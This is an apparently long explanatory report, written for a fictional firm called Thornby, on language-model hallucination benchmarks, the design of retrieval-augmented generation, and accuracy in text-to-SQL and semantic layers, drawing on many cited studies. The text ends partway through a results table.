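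Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. The scoring is meant to correct the incentive Kalai and colleagues described, under which a model loses nothing by guessing. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. At launch, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions because the firm dropped those that had become too easy to show differences between models.

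Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the exact definition of the "hallucination rate":

> incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so it measures how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. A "hallucination" here is a false statement about the world, because the model has no source that its answer could contradict.

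Artificial Analysis reports the rates for OpenAI's two newest models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and covers Google's and Anthropic's in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
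| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The 59% in the top row is the share of questions GPT-6.2 Astra answered wrongly out of those it did not answer correctly, not out of all questions. A model with a higher rate can therefore make fewer errors overall. For example, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly and has a rate of 59% gives a wrong answer to 59% of the remaining 10%, or 5.9% of all questions. A model that answers only 40% correctly and has a rate of 11% gives a wrong answer to 11% of the remaining 60%, or 6.6% of all questions.

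The published figures limit how many wrong answers the real models can have given. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has the highest accuracy at 79%, with GPT-6.2 Astra behind it. Astra therefore failed to answer at least 21% of the questions correctly, and at its rate of 59%, it gave wrong answers to at least about 12% of all questions. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to at most 4%, whatever its accuracy. In this case the model with the higher rate also made more errors, with Astra giving at least three times as many wrong answers as Argon.

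A model can have the best overall score despite a high hallucination rate. Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It answers 79% of questions correctly, so about 12% of its answers must be wrong. By the same arithmetic as before, its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, nearly the same as Astra's. It leads the table because it answers more questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still have a low rate if it usually declines to answer the others.

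The AA-Omniscience percentages are not comparable with Vectara's. Suppose a model summarises 100 articles, refuses none, and makes errors in ten. Vectara would report 10%. The AA-Omniscience formula leaves out the 90 good summaries and divides ten errors by ten failures, which gives 100%. A model that never declines and never gives a partly right answer scores 100% on that formula even if it gets only one question in a thousand wrong. Vectara's test also gives the model a source and AA-Omniscience does not, so the rates would not be comparable even if both used the same formula.

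Carbon guessed on 4% of the questions it could not answer correctly at medium effort, and on 11% at high effort. Extra reasoning may lead the model to produce a plausible answer where it would otherwise have declined, though these figures alone cannot confirm that. The difference is a reason for a company to ask for results at the setting it will use.

A model's place in a general ranking is a poor guide to how often it hallucinates. Artificial Analysis assigns only 5% of its overall Intelligence Index to avoiding hallucination on this test, so cutting GPT-6.2 Astra's rate from 59% to 4% would add less than three points to its index score. The model ranked second in November with the 59% rate.

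For Thornby, the closed-book rate matters most for questions that the board papers don't answer, where declining is the only correct response. On those questions, a model that guesses on half of what it cannot answer correctly is more worrying than one that guesses on 4%. But the closed-book test supplies no documents, and a model may guess more or less often when it is given board papers and told to use nothing else. Asking for a figure that the papers omit, such as net profit, is a more direct test.

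### The same questions with a source and without one

To isolate the effect of a source, a tester has to ask the same model the same questions with and without it. The FACTS researchers did something close to this while building their search test. They took questions about obscure subjects from Wikipedia and made them harder by replacing a name with a description, for example changing "the birthplace of John Lennon" to "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". Gemini models of the time answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it.

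An improvement of eight percentage points is small for a tool that can look up the answer. The model first had to identify the person from the description and then search again for the fact, and if either step failed, it didn't have the right page. Unlike supplying the correct document, search doesn't guarantee that the model has the right source. The models in that comparison are also several generations old.

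The finished test allows a second comparison, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers removed every question that this model had answered correctly without search, so its score without search on the remaining 1,884 questions was zero by design. With search, it answered 60.0% correctly, declined to answer 21.5% and got 18.5% wrong. The selection exaggerates the gain from search, because the model's answers vary between attempts and it would probably get a few questions right by chance if asked again without search. The 18.5% error rate is more informative than the gain, because it shows how often the model gave a wrong answer even with a search engine available.

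All four models in the table gave wrong answers less often on the FACTS search questions than on the closed-book ones, though the two columns are only loosely comparable because the questions differ. The proportional drop was largest for Claude 4.5 Opus, from 55.5% to 9.9%, and smallest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 34.9% to 23.5%.

A cautious model benefits in another way, because search lets it answer many questions it would otherwise decline. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the closed-book questions and answered 16.4% wrongly. With search, it declined 22.5% and answered 9.6% wrongly. Its errors fell by less than half as a share of all questions, but as a share of the questions it answered, they fell from about 51% to 12%. The main improvement, which the share of wrong answers alone doesn't show, was that correct answers rose from 16% to 68% of all questions.

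An older comparison, from law, is closer to professional work. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to GPT-4 without retrieval and to commercial research tools that retrieve cases and statutes before answering. They counted a response as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support its claim. GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of its responses, while the tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, hallucinated in 17% to 33%. Providers were advertising retrieval at the time as a way to eliminate or avoid hallucination.

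Retrieval was therefore associated with a failure rate roughly a quarter to three fifths lower. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the commercial tools differ from GPT-4 in their prompts and software as well as in their access to documents. The products date from 2024 and may have improved since. The study remains useful for its definition, which counts a true statement with an irrelevant citation as a failure, as it would be for a lawyer who relied on that citation in court.

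Newer legal tests are similarly strict. In its version of a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey, Artificial Analysis checks each finished piece of work against the documents supplied for the task. Work that contains a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. The same rule is sensible for a board paper, where one invented cause can undo the value of a dozen correct figures.

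Across these comparisons, access to a source cut wrong answers by about a quarter to four fifths, except in the early pair of Gemini results, where the share of questions not answered correctly fell only from 70% to 62%. The remaining error rate depends heavily on the task. With the right article already in the prompt, the best model on Vectara's test produced a faulty summary about one time in 30, and some of the strongest models did so more than one time in ten. The four models in the table got 10% to 24% of hard questions wrong when they had to find their own evidence.

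Those last figures combine two kinds of failure, since the model may have misread a good page or never found one. A company can do little about misreading except choose another model, change the prompt or check the output. It has much more control over which documents the model receives.

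## Retrieving the documents an answer should rest on

Retrieval means searching a collection for passages relevant to a request and giving them to the model. Doing this before the model answers is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Thornby's quarterly papers are short enough to fit whole in a prompt, but its years of contracts, emails, forecasts and sales reports are not.

Suppose in October 2026, before anyone has written the quarterly papers, Thornby's finance director asks such a system, "Is any large contract about to end?" Thornby's largest customer is Calder Homes, a housebuilder, and no file yet states when its contract ends. Page 2 of the agreement gives a start date of 1 February 2024, and a clause on page 19 sets a term of 36 months from that date. A sales report shows that Calder Homes provides 22% of revenue. The system has to find all three facts and work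 out that the contract ends on 31 January 2027.

### Choosing and dating the collection

Someone first has to decide which files the system may search. A wide collection is more likely to contain the answer, but it also contains more old versions and near-copies. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) generated about 500,000 messages, emails, tickets and other documents for a fictional technology company. They searched samples ranging from 5,000 documents to the full set, and as the collection grew, fewer of the documents needed for an answer appeared in the top ten results.

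An old document can do more damage than a missing one. If Thornby's March forecast, "We expect Calder Homes to renew", is in the collection without a date, the model can repeat it faithfully in October, when the sales team knows that nobody has agreed a renewal. Recording each file's date, the subsidiary it belongs to and whether a later version has replaced it lets the search skip superseded files unless someone asks for them. This is better than deleting old files, because people can still look up what the company expected in March.

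Software also has to convert each file to text, and later steps, including search, cannot repair its mistakes. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) worked with the 780-page annual accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat. The conversion turned an interest rate of 11.00% into 1100 and put the decimal point in the table cell below. Errors of that size affected only 11 rows of figures, about 0.09%.

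### Splitting documents into passages

The next step is to cut each document into passages, so that a search can return one clause instead of 40 pages. Shorter passages match a question more precisely, but they are more likely to separate a fact from the text that explains it.

In the Gujarat accounts, the heading that gives a figure's unit is typically 13 lines above the figure. Some tables are in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million), so confusing the two makes a figure wrong by a factor of 100. Tamang and colleagues compared two ways of splitting text into passages, counting the passages containing figures that had lost their unit or year. One method splits the text by length, and the other looks back up to 200 lines for the headings and copies them into the passage.

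| Passage length | No unit: simple split / headings copied | No year: simple split / headings copied |
|---|---|---|
| 800 characters | 67.4% / 14.7% | 73.8% / 30.1% |
| 2,000 characters | 18.0% / 0.3% | 45.9% / 28.9% |
| 4,000 characters | 5.4% / 0.4% | 40.5% / 27.2% |

Copying the headings nearly solved the problem of units in the longer passages. But at every passage length, more than a quarter of passages still had no year, because these accounts can give the year only once for a table that runs over many pages.

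Thornby's customer list has the same weakness. If the split separates the heading "% of revenue" from the row below it, the row becomes "Calder Homes, 22", which could lead to the earlier mistake of turning 22% into £22m.

A poor split also loses the contract's end date. Pages 2 and 19 of the agreement will be in separate passages at any sensible length, and "36 months from the Start Date" is no use without the start date. Two common remedies don't help here because they restore only nearby text, and Thornby's two facts are 17 pages apart. The first remedy is to let neighbouring passages overlap. *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (2026) compared overlaps of 0%, 25% and 50%, and found that 25% gave the best retrieval. The second is to retrieve a short passage and add its neighbours before the model reads it. Lumer, Melich and colleagues (2025)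 did this with company filings in *Rethinking Retrieval*, a study from the accounting firm PwC, and a judge model preferred the resulting answers in 65% of comparisons.

A label on every passage would work better, such as "Calder Homes supply agreement, Thornby Tools, starts 1 February 2024". In *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering*, Dadopoulos, Ladas and colleagues (2025) had a model write labels listing each passage's topics, the companies it mentions and the questions it could answer. Adding the labels, with the rest of the system unchanged, raised the score on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, from 38.9 to 44.1 out of 100. The score combines the accuracy and completeness of the answers. Because a model can get a label wrong, Thornby should have a person check the dates and party names in the labels for its largest contracts.

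### Indexing by words and by meaning

An index lets software search the passages quickly. A word index finds passages that share words with the question. The usual ranking formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words, less and less credit for each repetition, and no advantage to a passage for being long. If a word occurs in *n* of *N* passages, its weight is

ln((*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5) + 1).

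In a collection of 10,000 passages, "contract" might occur in 2,000 and have a weight of 1.6, while "Calder" occurs in 20 and has a weight of 6.2. The director's question contains no word as rare as "Calder". If the clause on page 19 uses "expires" instead of "end", a word search may miss it. Differences in number format cause similar misses. In the Gujarat accounts, an exact search for 48964.89 did not find 48,964.89.

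An index by meaning uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software turns the question into a vector *q* and compares it with each passage vector *p* by their cosine similarity, (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖), which is 1 when the directions are the same. This allows "expires" to match "about to end". But the search can struggle to tell one page of figures from another, or one standard contract from another, because their meanings are so similar.

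In a test by Sun and colleagues on internal company documents, a system using word search answered 68.8% of questions correctly, against 51.4% for search by meaning. Word search also did better on questions phrased to avoid the documents' wording, by 44.8% to 32.8%. The embedding models used in search by meaning learn mostly from public text, which may explain why they handle project names and internal abbreviations poorly. However, the documents are synthetic, and most of the researchers work for Onyx, an AI software company.

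The result does not hold everywhere. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 162 questions about the manuals for three factory machines. Answers were correct 65.4% of the time with search by meaning and about 61% of the time with word search.

Many systems therefore use both and add the two scores with a chosen weight, but this can give worse results. On FinanceBench, Dadopoulos and colleagues scored 32.9 with search by meaning alone and 30.4 with the combination, which brought in more irrelevant passages.

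### Measuring what the search finds

A first version of Thornby's system might return these five passages for the director's question:

| Rank | Passage | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier agreement: "Either party may end this contract on 90 days' notice" | No, a standard clause |
| 2 | Calder Homes agreement, page 19: term of 36 months | Yes |
| 3 | An agreement of the subsidiary Thornby Ireland, with an almost identical clause | No, a small customer |
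| 4 | Third-quarter sales report: Calder Homes provided 22% of revenue | Yes |
| 5 | March forecast: "We expect Calder Homes to renew" | No, superseded |

The search ranked two other relevant passages in the collection too low to return. One is page 2 of the agreement, which gives the start date, and the other is an October sales note recording that no renewal is in place.

Retrieval recall is the share of relevant passages that the search returns, here two of four, or 50%. Retrieval precision is the share of returned passages that are relevant, here two of five, or 40%. Returning 20 passages might capture all four relevant ones and raise recall to 100%, but precision would fall to 20%, and the model would have to pick out those four from among 16 irrelevant passages.

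Average recall can hide the loss of a passage that an answer needs. If the search found every relevant passage except page 2, recall would be 75%, but the answer would still have no date. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a question was about two organisations but all the top passages covered only one. Thornby should therefore also count how often the search returns everything an answer needs.

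When an answer is wrong, it helps to check what happened to the evidence. *Fin-RATE* distinguishes evidence that the search never found, evidence that it ranked too low, and evidence that reached the model among misleading passages. If the page containing the evidence is not in the top 100 results, the way the documents are split or indexed needs work. If it is at rank 14, better ranking may be enough.

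### Re-ranking the results

A re-ranker is a second model that processes the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. It is slower than comparing vectors, but it can assess whether a passage is relevant to the particular question. Dadopoulos and colleagues' system fetched 25 candidates by combined search and kept the best seven. Re-ranking raised the system's score from 30.4 to 38.9 and cut the share of hallucinated claims from 26.0% to 12.2%.

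Lumer and colleagues report an even larger effect on 50 questions. Re-ranking raised the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top five results from half to all, though a larger test would probably not produce a perfect score. It also increased the average search time from 0.2 to 2 seconds. On the Gujarat accounts, the combined search did worse than plain word search even with re-ranking, with 29.4% of questions answered correctly compared with 51.0%.

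A re-ranker can still place standard wording too high. *FinSAgent* (Chi, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, when asked for the main risks facing the carmaker Zeekr, ranked general passages on listing rules and data regulation above those on Zeekr's dependence on sales in China. The general passages are about risk, just as the supplier's notice clause at the top of Thornby's results is about ending a contract.

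Retrieval is harder still when documents are nearly identical. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) tested a standard system on a pool of 362 similar contracts, and over 95% of its retrievals came from the wrong contract. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (2025) proposes choosing the document first and searching for passages only within it. That would keep Thornby Ireland's contracts out of an answer about the parent company, but if the system chooses the wrong document, it can't retrieve the right passage. When Dadopoulos and colleagues had a model pick the files and rewrite the question before searching, the share of expected facts that appeared in the retrieved passages fell from 50.7% to 47.7%. Filtering on a recorded field, such as the subsidiary's name, is safer than having a model choose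 the file.

### The prompt, and permission not to answer

The software then puts the best passages into a prompt, each with its file name, date and page. The question goes last, since some models handle material in the middle of a long input less accurately. The prompt should also tell the model to use only these passages, point out any conflict between them, and state what is missing if they are not enough to answer the question.

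If the search returns the sales report but nothing from the Calder Homes agreement, a good answer would be:

> The passages do not include a contract with Calder Homes, which provided 22% of third-quarter revenue, so they do not show when that contract ends. Other large contracts may also be missing.

Three passages are enough to support a "yes" to the director's question. The answer "No large contract is about to end" is dangerous because supporting it requires the end date of every large contract, and a search that returns a fixed number of passages may miss some.

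*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this distinction. A set of passages is sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in them, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Page 19 of the Calder Homes agreement is highly relevant to the director's question but insufficient by itself. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so software can apply it without knowing the right answer, and a superseded forecast can count as sufficient.

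The researchers had a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judge whether passages were sufficient to answer a question. It agreed with human experts on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then used it to sort the questions in three public datasets by whether the passages were sufficient. When they were not, all the models tested often gave a wrong answer, even though they could have declined to answer.

Supplying passages also made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Part of that rise may be because the questions with insufficient passages were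 harder.

Joren and colleagues argue against having a system decline whenever the passages are insufficient, because models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, by guessing between a few options or filling gaps from training. They propose selective abstention, in which a simple statistical model predicts the risk of hallucination from the sufficiency verdict and the answering model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The system declines when that risk passes a chosen threshold. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% compared with using the model's confidence alone. For one combination of model and dataset, including the sufficiency verdict brought no improvement.

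Thornby has reason to prefer the simple rule, because a director cannot tell whether the system's guess about a contract is correct. However, the system will decline more questions under this rule, including some it would have answered correctly.

These models are now several generations old, and newer results are mixed. Sun and colleagues included 20 questions whose answers were not in the collection, and GPT-5.4 handled all 20 correctly with every search method. Tamang and colleagues gave the older Gemini 2.5 Pro five unanswerable questions, some with a false premise, such as a request for an interest rate when the accounts give only amounts of interest. It answered four of them with search by meaning and two with word search.

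Telling a model to abstain gives little protection against a wrong passage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and tested whether small models told to abstain would decline to answer. As the title indicates, the instruction did not work. Such a passage may not look suspicious, so the dates and version records have to be right before the search starts.

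### Whole documents in the prompt

Some current models accept a million tokens or more, so a company can skip the search and supply entire documents. This removes the risk that the search misses a relevant page. Hamilton and colleagues put all three machine manuals into every prompt and got 73.1% correct answers, compared with 65.4% for the better of their two search methods, but each question cost 26 times as much. Both models they used, the small GPT-5.4 mini and nano, did best with the whole manuals.

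Chi and colleagues made a similar comparison on FinanceBench, where the evidence for a question is usually in a single annual report. A model that read the entire report scored 2.98 out of 5 for correctness and gave fully correct answers to 64 of 143 questions. A basic retrieval system did worse, scoring 2.21. A system that splits the question among several specialised searches did best, scoring 3.32, but the researchers who ran the test had also built that system.

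Many collections are too large to fit in a model's input. The 1,200 filings that Lumer and colleagues searched average 73,175 tokens each, or about 88 million in total. GPT-5.5 accepts up to 1.05 million tokens, enough for 14 filings of average length. For Thornby, the practical choice is to search for the right documents and then supply a short contract whole, so that the model receives pages 2 and 19 together.

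### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent is a model that can use tools and decide what to do next. An agent with a search tool can read page 19, identify the Start Date as missing, and search again for it. The table shows the share of questions each approach answered correctly in three of the studies.

| Study | Word search | Search by meaning | Agent searching by words | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
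| Tamang and colleagues, state accounts | 51.0% | 15.7% (35.3% at best settings) | 58.8% | – |
| Sun and colleagues, company files | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% | – |
| Hamilton and colleagues, machine manuals | 61% | 65.4% | – | 73.1% |

The agent did best on the Gujarat accounts, but it answered only four more of the 51 questions correctly than word search did, which could be chance. It also cost almost three times as much per question. The choice of search tool mattered more than searching repeatedly, because an agent that could only search by meaning answered 27.5% correctly. Tamang and colleagues also disclose that an earlier, 25-question version of their test found no significant difference between any two systems. They then added questions of a kind they knew search by meaning handles badly.

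In the company files, the agent gave fewer correct answers than word search but more complete ones, covering 61.1% of the expected facts against 56.0%. Its advantage in finding documents was clearest for questions that, like "Is any large contract about to end?", require every relevant file. For these questions, it found 59.0% of the needed documents, compared with 46.5% for word search. It still missed about two in five, and it could take up to ten minutes per question.

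Agents don't always use the chance to search again. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent against a fixed sequence of rewriting the question, searching and re-ranking the results. The agent repeated its search in only 10% of cases, and when it did, on average 53% of the results were documents it had already retrieved. On a set of finance questions, the fixed sequence scored 51.0 out of 100 for ranking relevant documents highly, and the agent scored 43.4. The agent was better at rewriting questions in general, though not on the finance set.

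### Whether retrieval is becoming unnecessary

Some developers think that long prompts and agents have made this machinery obsolete. daily.dev's *The RAG Obituary* summarises the argument of someone who has built financial research tools. Models that once accepted 4,000 tokens now accept over two million, and an agent with simple search commands can open complete documents and follow their cross-references, so a company doesn't need to split documents into passages or maintain an index. AkitaOnRails' *Is RAG Dead?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, searches by word without a vector database and treats stored notes as hints to verify.

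Husain and Clavié (2025), in *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead*, agree that the simple design of 2023, which only compared vectors, deserves the criticism, because squeezing a document into one vector loses information. But a model still has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it, and sending a million-token prompt with every question is still expensive.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as retrieval. An agent that searches a folder for "Calder" and reads the matching pages is doing retrieval by any ordinary definition. The evidence from financial and company documents counts against relying on vector search alone. It does not show that a company can ignore how its files are chosen, dated and searched, since an agent can open a superseded forecast as easily as an index can return one.

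To answer the director's question, Thornby may do better to invest in a table of all its contracts, with each one's value and end date, than in a better search. A short database query could then list every large contract ending in the next six months, and an empty result would mean there were none.

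## Getting figures from the database instead of the model

A query on a table of contracts can give a complete answer because the database software goes through every row. Sales figures should also come from a query. Thornby's third-quarter revenue of £48.2m is the sum of several hundred thousand orders, far more than fit in a prompt, and predicting the next word is an unreliable way to add them up. A database adds them exactly and returns the same total until the records change, and an accountant can read the query. The model only has to turn a director's question into a query, usually in SQL, the standard language for requesting data from a database.

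### Queries that run and are still wrong

Suppose Thornby's database held only three orders:

| Order | Value | Status | Rows for this order in the deliveries table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | £6,000 | Completed | 3 |
| 102 | £2,500 | Completed | 1 |
| 103 | £1,500 | Cancelled | 0 |

Thornby's finance team leaves cancelled orders out of revenue, so the right total is £8,500. This query returns it:

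```
SELECT SUM(value) FROM orders WHERE status <> 'Cancelled';
```

Without the filter that starts at "WHERE", the total is £10,000. If the model also includes delivery dates by joining the two tables, which means matching each order to its deliveries, order 101 appears three times, once per delivery, and the total becomes 3 × £6,000 + £2,500 = £20,500. A query could also use the wrong table, such as one of price quotes, and add up sales that never happened.

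All of these queries run without an error message and return a plausible amount in pounds. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* that nothing in the result of a wrong query marks it as wrong.

Double counting is especially hard to notice in testing. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) gives the example of a retailer with two sales tables. One has a row per customer, sales channel and date, and the other has a row per customer, product and date. If a customer buys four products through two channels on one day, joining the tables produces eight rows. Revenue from the channel table then counts four times, and units from the product table count twice. With one product and one channel, the join produces a single row and the totals are right, so a test on a small sample can miss the error. The usual remedy is to bring both tables to the same level of detail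 before joining them. For Thornby, that means one row per order, with its deliveries already counted.

*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) examined 174 queries that ran but returned wrong results, and estimated that 60–70% added up or grouped the data at the wrong level. Errors in joins and filters accounted for an estimated 15–20% each, so a company has to guard against all three kinds of error.

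A query can pass a test that compares its result with the correct one without answering the question asked, which *ESQ-Bench* (2026) calls "silent divergence". On the databases supplied with Spider, a widely used set of test questions, Liu and colleagues found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries returned identical results. Fewer than 1% of those pairs still matched when the researchers ran the queries on several databases. If Thornby tests its system on a month with no cancelled orders, a query that doesn't exclude them will pass. The test data should include a cancelled order and an order with several deliveries.

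### How well current models write queries

Scores on standard tests have become very high. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider, rose from 23.8% at its release to 96.7%. It also cites an audit that found errors in 62.8% of that test's released reference queries, so a high score may partly measure agreement with incorrect queries.

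Tomitsuka and colleagues, who work at the data company TextQL, built their own test, which is closer to a real company's database. It simulates a food delivery business with 81 million orders, recorded in 235 linked tables. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored at least 95 out of 100 on only 34.8% of the tasks. Many tasks require more than reporting a figure, for example forecasting costs or banning fraudulent accounts, so this isn't a success rate for questions like "What was revenue last quarter?" However, the simulated database is cleaner than most, with no outdated tables or conflicting totals. The consultants who reviewed it said this was the biggest difference from their customers' systems.

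*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 104 questions that each required data from more than one database. The best agent answered 57% correctly. In 90% of the wrong answers, the agent had chosen the right data but made a faulty plan or wrote faulty code. Some of the difficulty came from customer or product codes written differently in each database, which is common in companies that have bought or merged with others.

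### Writing the definitions down

A table's column names rarely settle what a company means by "revenue". The rule "revenue excludes cancelled orders" has to come from somewhere, and in many companies an analyst simply remembers it. A semantic layer is an organisation's written definitions of its measures, filters and permitted table joins, in a form software can use. Thornby's might include:

- **Revenue:** the sum of order values before VAT, excluding cancelled orders, by invoice date.
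- **Gross margin:** revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, divided by revenue.
- **Stock:** the latest count for each product and warehouse, never a sum over several days.
- **Deliveries:** reduce to one row per order before joining to orders.
- **"Last quarter":** the last complete quarter of the financial year.

The simplest way to use these definitions is to put them in the prompt. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested this for Cube, a company that sells semantic layers. They wrote 100 questions about a Microsoft sample retail database with 25 tables covering sales, returns, stock and promotions, but dropped one because its reference query used too much memory. Each model received the list of tables and columns, either alone or with an 8,969-character document of definitions. It had one attempt per question and was not given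 the result of its query.

| Model | Correct without definitions | Correct with definitions | Questions right only with / only without definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 / 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 / 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 / 4 |

The gains are too large to be due to chance. The cheaper Sonnet 4.6 with the definitions also did much better than Opus 4.7 without them, so a company with no written definitions probably can't compensate by buying a somewhat stronger model. The test is too small to show whether the three models differ with the same information, and all three now have successors.

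Rumiantsau and Fokeev report that, without the definitions, models often answered stock questions with figures roughly a thousand times too high. The database records the quantity of every product in every shop once a day, and the models added up all the days. The data covers three years, or 1,096 days, so a shop that always had 500 drills in stock would appear to have 548,000. The document told the models to use the latest date for each product and shop, which corrected the answers to essentially every question of this kind.

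Other errors would be harder for a reader to notice. When a question mentioned "sales" without naming a channel, models used the wrong sales table, because the rule that "sales" means online sales by default appeared only in the document. When a question mentioned "last quarter", models counted back from today's date. The data ends in December 2009, so these queries returned no results.

Even with the definitions, 31–32% of the answers failed. Many of the failed questions needed either a long, multi-step query or a calculation that the document did not define, such as a percentile or a correlation. A few were ambiguous. Rumiantsau and Fokeev expect a longer document to fix such failures, but they did not test one.

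Cube has a commercial interest in the result. The analyst who wrote the document knew the dataset, though not the final wording of the questions. A company writing definitions before it knows what its directors will ask may gain less. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under test, also marked the answers. Since it marked both the answers given with definitions and those given without, its dual role is unlikely to explain a gain of 17 to 23 percentage points.

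### Letting software write the query

A model can misapply a definition in its prompt. Some semantic layers prevent this by having software write the SQL. The model only selects from a list, for example "revenue" by "region" for "third quarter", and the software adds the formula, joins and filters the same way every time.

dbt Labs, which sells such a system, compared it with SQL written by a model. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, used 11 questions about insurance data and ran each one 20 times. On tables prepared for the purpose, the semantic layer gave correct answers 98.2% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% with GPT-5.3 Codex. When the models wrote their own SQL for the same tables, they scored 90.0% and 84.1%.

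The preparation made a large difference. On the original tables, the semantic layer answered none of the questions that needed more joins than the software could handle, while GPT-5.3 Codex answered all of them correctly by writing SQL. A model then helped to add three new tables, after which the semantic layer could cover every question in the test. The test had only 11 questions, too few to estimate reliably how often a director's question would fall outside the definitions.

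Ganz and Perigaud argue that how each approach fails matters more than the scores. A semantic layer that can't answer returns an error message, whereas model-written SQL can return a plausible wrong number. For a board paper, the error message is clearly better. But their claim that the semantic layer never silently returns wrong data is too strong. A model can select "orders" when the director meant "revenue", and if somebody defines revenue incorrectly, the software will repeat the mistake in every report.

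Keeping the definitions complete therefore takes ongoing work. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) traces many of its agent's failures to joins or columns that nobody had described. Thornby could log every question its system can't answer and have an analyst add the missing definitions each month.

### Checking each query against rules

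A company can also let the model write SQL and have software reject queries that break the rules. Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, describes a system of this kind, built around reporting for car dealers. It works as follows:

1. Software puts the definitions into the prompt, together with the permitted joins, the required filters and the rule for which rows this user may see.
2. The model identifies the measure, grouping and period in the question. It then writes a query, or abstains and gives a reason, such as "undefined metric".
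3. Software checks the query against seven kinds of rule. The tables and columns must exist, the formula must match the approved one, and the joins must be on the approved list. Counts must be at the right level of detail, the required filters and the user's access restriction must be present, and the query must not scan more data than necessary.
4. If the query breaks a rule, the software sends the model a list of the violations. The model can revise its query up to three times, or abstain.
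5. The user receives the answer with the SQL, the definitions, the filters and any warnings.

In one test question, the manager of the West region asks, "What was service revenue last month?" The test sets the date as 5 July 2026, so last month is June. A model given only the list of tables added up what customers paid for labour and parts on repair orders closed in June, which sounds reasonable. The table compares its query with GROUND's.

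| Condition | Model with only the list of tables | GROUND |
|---|---|---|
| Closing date in June 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Repair order has the status "closed" | No | Yes |
| Customer is a retail customer | No | Yes |
| Line on the order has the status "posted" | No | Yes |
| Dealer is active | No | Yes |
| Dealer is in the West region | No | Yes |

The simpler query returns revenue for every region, including work that the company doesn't count as service revenue. Nothing in the column names indicates that the company excludes such work. For another question, about the number of repair orders per month, the same model counted each line on an order as a separate order, while GROUND counted each order number once.

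Pillai compared four systems, all using Claude Opus 4.8, on 100 questions about synthetic dealer data. Of these, 82 needed a query, and the other 18 required the system to abstain or ask for clarification. A second test used 40 questions about real US vehicle-safety records, including 271,718 consumer complaints.

| What the system had | Correct values, dealer data | Correct values, vehicle-safety data | Questions on which it broke the access rule, dealer / vehicle-safety |
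|---|---|---|---|
| List of tables and columns | 0% | 65% | 78% / 33% |
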